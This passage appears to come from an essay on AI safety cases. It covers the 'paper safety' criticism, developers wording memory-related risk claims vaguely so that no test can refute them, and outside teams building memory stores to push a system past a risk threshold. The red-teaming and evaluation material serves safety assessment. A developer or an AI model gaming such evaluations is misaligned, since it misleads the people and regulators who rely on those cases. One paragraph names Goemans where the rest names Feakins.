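Critics of safety cases worry that a company will decide to release a product and only then write the argument for its safety. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety", a document that justifies whatever the company already planned to do. Feakins and colleagues discuss a version of this criticism from the AI safety researcher Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. They also cite critics who worry that a developer may stop testing once it has produced one convincing case.

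Claims about memory could easily go wrong in this way. If an outside team finds a memory store that takes the system over the threshold, the developer can always say that no real customer would have such a store. The developer can also make the claim so vague that no result would contradict it, for instance by saying that memory has no meaningful effect on risk.

Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout a system's life, so the critics are describing safety cases done badly. This is a fair account of good practice, but it doesn't show that AI companies will follow it, especially when they write and judge their own cases. A more practical protection is to put numbers in the claims before the tests begin. One good experiment can disprove the claim that "no store of up to 60 sessions raises the success rate above 60%", particularly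 if the company has agreed in advance to let an outside team build the store.

Cost is a more serious objection in biology than in cybersecurity, because a laboratory trial comparing several memory states would need so many people that no company is likely to repeat one every six months. Claims about memory in biology will probably have to rest on expert judgment and on stand-in tasks that a computer can score.

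Goemans and colleagues also acknowledge that no safety case can be proven complete, since there is always another attacker or another way of using the system to consider. A developer that can't yet support a claim about large memory stores can still make a narrower one. It could release the product with a cap of 20 sessions, test that thoroughly, and raise the cap only when it has evidence for the larger size.
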